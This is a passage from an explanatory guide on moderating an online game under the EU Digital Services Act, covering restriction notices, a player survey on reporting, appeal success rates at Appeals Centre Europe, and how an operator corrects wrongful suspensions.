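> We have hidden your message of 5 December 2026, which begins "My husband shoots better", from players in Russia. It follows our code of conduct, and players elsewhere can still read it. Russian law restricts some statements about same-sex relationships, and section 9 of our terms says that we hide such statements from players there. This restriction ends on 1 June 2027 unless we renew it. A member of our staff made the decision. We have not penalised you or changed your conduct record. You may receive this notice even if nobody in your match was in Russia. You can appeal free of charge until 5 June 2027. You can also go to a certified dispute settlement body or a court.

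To keep the notice from revealing who was in the lobby, the operator has to regularly review a sample of the messages its filter marked "unsure", even if nobody complained, and send the same notice when it restricts one. Otherwise the first sentence of the last paragraph would be misleading. The operator should also keep its copy of the notice out of the player's conduct record and delete it once the time for appeals has passed, so that it doesn't build a list of gay players.

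The two complainants need replies as well. The reply to the player in Russia should say that the operator has hidden the message under a local rule and found no breach of its code of conduct. It shouldn't mention the author's sexuality or country, or call the message propaganda, because the complainant could pass the reply to the police.

### What players expect from a report

In *I Don't Have Faith in the Developers to Use My Feedback*, Yin, Shen and Xiao (2026) studied what players want when they report someone. They surveyed 98 people through the recruitment site Prolific, then interviewed 19 players they had recruited through their university. Survey respondents rated statements from 1 to 5, with higher scores for stronger motives or agreement.

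| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| I report to prevent future toxic behaviour | 4.62 |
| I report to hold players accountable | 4.36 |
| I report for satisfaction or closure | 3.10 |
| My reports typically lead to the consequences I expect | 3.32 |
| It is important to know whether the player was punished | 3.69 |
| If the player escaped punishment, I would want to know why | 3.79 |

Players described less flattering motives in the interviews. Most said they acted out of both public spirit and revenge, and one admitted to reporting people for fun after losing. The difference may be partly because people like to present themselves well in surveys.

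Players' trust in a reporting system depended on what they thought of the developer, whether they saw behaviour improve and whether they heard back. One interviewee compared the usual vague message about a successful report to a placebo, because it doesn't specify the penalty. Players generally trusted people more than AI with ambiguous cases, though some pointed out that people also make mistakes and couldn't read every report.

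Yin and colleagues ran no statistical tests on the survey and didn't test whether better feedback changes how players behave. Most of the games their interviewees discussed in depth were team games such as League of Legends and Valorant. Still, the operator has good reason to tell the German player that it temporarily suspended the Californian for hate speech, and why it didn't ban him permanently. It can do this without disclosing the rest of the Californian's record.

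All the interviewees believed that several reports make a penalty more likely than one, and some saw this as a safeguard against unfair reports. But the message about the husband still wouldn't break the baseline if ten players in Russia reported it. A reviewer can use the number of reports to choose which case to open first, but shouldn't use it to decide the outcome. Under Article 23 of the Digital Services Act, platforms must also, after a warning, temporarily stop processing notices from people who frequently send clearly unfounded ones.

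### How often appeals succeed

The European Commission reported in February 2026 that platforms had reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions users had appealed internally since the act took effect. It also found that 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' own terms, not the law. Most appeals will therefore be about those terms, as the Californian's would.

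Appeals Centre Europe, one of the outside settlement bodies, made about 10,300 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Decisions took 65 days on average. It covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, but no games.

| Type of case the centre could review | Platform decisions overturned |
|---|---|
| All types | 59% |
| Content the platform left up | 63% |
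| Content the platform removed | 52% |
| Account suspensions | 35% |

People are more likely to challenge decisions that look wrong, so none of these percentages is an error rate for moderation as a whole. About half of the reviewed cases were complaints that a platform had left up hate speech, so the 59% figure largely reflects those complaints. The rate for suspensions is the best guide to game bans, but it comes from fewer than 150 cases.

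The centre had received more than 5,000 eligible disputes over suspensions. In 72% of them, the platform didn't send the content that had led to the ban, so the centre decided for the user by default. Counting these decisions with the cases it reviewed would put the users' success rate at 88%, but that figure would reflect missing evidence more than bad moderation. A game that deletes voice clips after 14 days would often have no evidence to send.

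Even a successful appeal may not change anything, because the decisions aren't binding. Appeals Centre Europe doesn't receive consistent data on whether platforms follow them. Eder, Russo and colleagues used 2025 data from several settlement bodies in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* and also found that the system was limited by how far platforms took part and shared information. Two of the researchers work for User Rights, itself a settlement body, but the high share of default decisions supports their conclusion.

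The centre checks whether a platform followed its own policies and doesn't take disputes about illegal content. If the centre covered the lobby's game, it could consider whether the slogan broke the hate-speech rule, but the German player would need another body or a court to decide whether the slogan broke section 86a.

### Undoing a mistake

Suppose the Californian appeals, and more of the recording shows that he was repeating the slogan to object to another player who had just used it. The operator has to lift the suspension everywhere at once, including on regional servers run by partners. If it has reported the penalty to tournament organisers or private servers, it has to send them the correction too. It can also extend any subscription by the days he lost.

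The appeal will probably take longer than three days, so having his record corrected may matter more to him than getting his account back. If the operator leaves the violation on his record, he will be penalised as a repeat offender the next time he breaks the rules. In a case from Romania, Appeals Centre Europe told TikTok to restore a user's content and remove the strike from the account, and TikTok did both. If the lobby's operator trains models on past decisions, it should also correct the label on the clip. It should tell the German player that the result has changed. If it had reported the Californian to the police, it would have to send them a correction, though it couldn't make them delete the report.

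An appeal doesn't always end in full restoration. A Czech photographer challenged Facebook's removal of an artistic nude in December 2025. The centre recommended restoring it for adults only, and Facebook put the photo back in March 2026.

Suppose the German player appeals because he thinks a passing remark about his husband isn't propaganda. A new reviewer asks a Russian lawyer whether the operator could defend showing the message. If the lawyer says yes, the operator makes it visible again and deletes the record of the restriction. The operator also removes the words about an author's own partner from the overlay, dates the new version, repeats its tests and relabels the past cases that the change affects. If the lawyer says no, the message stays hidden, and the player can take the dispute to a settlement body or a court.

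The operator should then look for other players affected by the same mistake. Suppose a faulty rule led to 1,000 wrongful suspensions, a tenth of those players appealed, and reviewers corrected 90% of the appeals. That would fix 90 suspensions and leave 910 in place. Uncorrected suspensions are likely to be more common in countries where the appeal form isn't in the players' language, so the operator has to search its past decisions in every country where it used the rule.
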